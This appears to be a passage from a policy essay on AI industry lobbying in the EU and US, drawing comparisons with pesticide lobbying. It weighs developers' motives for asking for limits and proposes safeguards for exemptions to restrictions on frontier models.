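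As with pesticides, some of the best evidence about AI lobbying in Brussels comes from documents that officials had to release. In June 2023, Time magazine used such documents to report that OpenAI, lobbying over the AI Act in 2022, had told EU officials that its general-purpose language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. This matches what OpenAI wanted, but other companies had made similar arguments, so it does not show that OpenAI caused the change.

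In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for the developers of general-purpose AI models in place of binding rules. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against strict rules, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. His move from government to industry is documented, but his effect on the French position is an inference, and France had its own reasons to support a promising national company. Despite this opposition, the final law kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most powerful.

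They had more success later with the timetable. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in important parts of the law. The Commission at first refused any delay, but in November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, by up to 16 months. It said the technical standards companies needed were late. That was true, and it was also one of the companies' complaints, so the order of events alone does not show how much of the change was due to lobbying and how much to an impractical deadline.

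The November proposal did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Delay can still be a substantial victory for a company, which can sell its product in the meantime.

### Election money in the United States

American AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future opposes a "patchwork" of state AI laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

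These are early commitments and gifts, not totals for the 2026 elections. They show which policies the donors wanted, but not whether the money changed a vote in Congress. Money and lobbying do not always succeed. Several large technology companies and investors supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

The spending also shows that AI companies are less united than the pesticide manufacturers were. Bayer and Syngenta both fought the restrictions on their products, whereas Anthropic funded candidates whom a group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, might oppose. But Brockman gave to the group personally, so his donation is not direct evidence of OpenAI's policy.

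### Anthropic's draft bill and its public position

Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill, which leaked. Six weeks after the leak, its chief executive, Amodei, published his proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so the two sets of proposals can be compared.

| Question | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Outside evaluators that certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
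| Who can block a model? | A court, if the danger is imminent | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What happens to state laws? | The bill overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

Safety advocates had criticised the draft as weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's essay is stricter on all three questions. He adds that complying with an AI law should not protect companies from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

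The reason the two texts differ is not documented. Anthropic may have responded to the criticism, or the draft may have been a compromise meant to win votes in Congress. A cynical explanation is that the company asks for strict rules in public because it does not expect them to pass. The next version of the bill will be better evidence than either text because it will show which of the essay's proposals Anthropic is willing to put into law.

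### Developers who ask for limits

Bayer and Syngenta offered to reduce dust and plant flowers but never asked for restrictions on neonicotinoids. Some AI developers do ask for limits on their own products. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. It noted that support for regulation had already brought Amodei's company accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to its own advantage.

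Some evidence suggests that the request is sincere. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees', and the training delay gave competitors a chance to catch up. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, agrees with its position on liability and state laws. But he objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, which encourages other companies to race as well.

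There is also evidence of self-interest. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so a reputation for safety helps the company recruit. Large developers can afford compliance costs that might deter smaller ones. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious setback.

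A third interpretation comes from a lawsuit that the Associated Press reported in September 2026. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because each company could have its own reasons for making them. But competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of rivals that slow down together, since customers might pay more for less. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

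These motives can coexist, and a regulator does not have to determine which is strongest. A rule that reduces a serious risk is useful even if it also benefits the company that proposed it. The regulator should check whether the rule burdens small competitors more than the risk justifies, and whether the company still supports the rule when the details become costly to it. If companies need to coordinate a delay, a public authority can set its length and conditions openly, which would also remove much of the suspicion of collusion.

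### Safeguards for exemptions

Any restriction on frontier AI would probably come with exemptions, such as for security research or medical uses. The French exemptions that survived constitutional review named the crops and had an end date. An AI exemption could similarly name the model version, the permitted use and the organisations that may use it. The House chairmen have proposed a similarly narrow restriction, which would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure.

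End dates on exemptions suit hosted models, because the developer can switch off access when the exemption expires. They are almost useless for open weights, which the developer cannot recall, just as the 120-day limit on emergency permits did little to restrict treated seed. A temporary exemption should therefore never allow a developer to publish the weights of a restricted model.

Governments can also follow one temporary exemption with another, as France did. For AI, a cap on total exemption time would work better than a limit on each permit. The cap would have to cover successor models, or a developer could restart the time limit by releasing a slightly different version.

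A named body should decide on exemptions, and it should have the expertise and authority to refuse them. It should assess both the need for an exemption and the risk, whereas EFSA's review of the sugar beet permits covered only the need. An AI regulator that assessed only need could approve an exemption because a hospital had no good alternative, without examining whether the model was secure.

Britain allowed treated beet seed only when the disease forecast was bad enough. A regulator could likewise let a developer skip a waiting period only if attackers were already exploiting a flaw that the new model could help fix. The developer should then have to report how many people used the model and for what, because the number of exemptions alone would be a poor measure of exposure.
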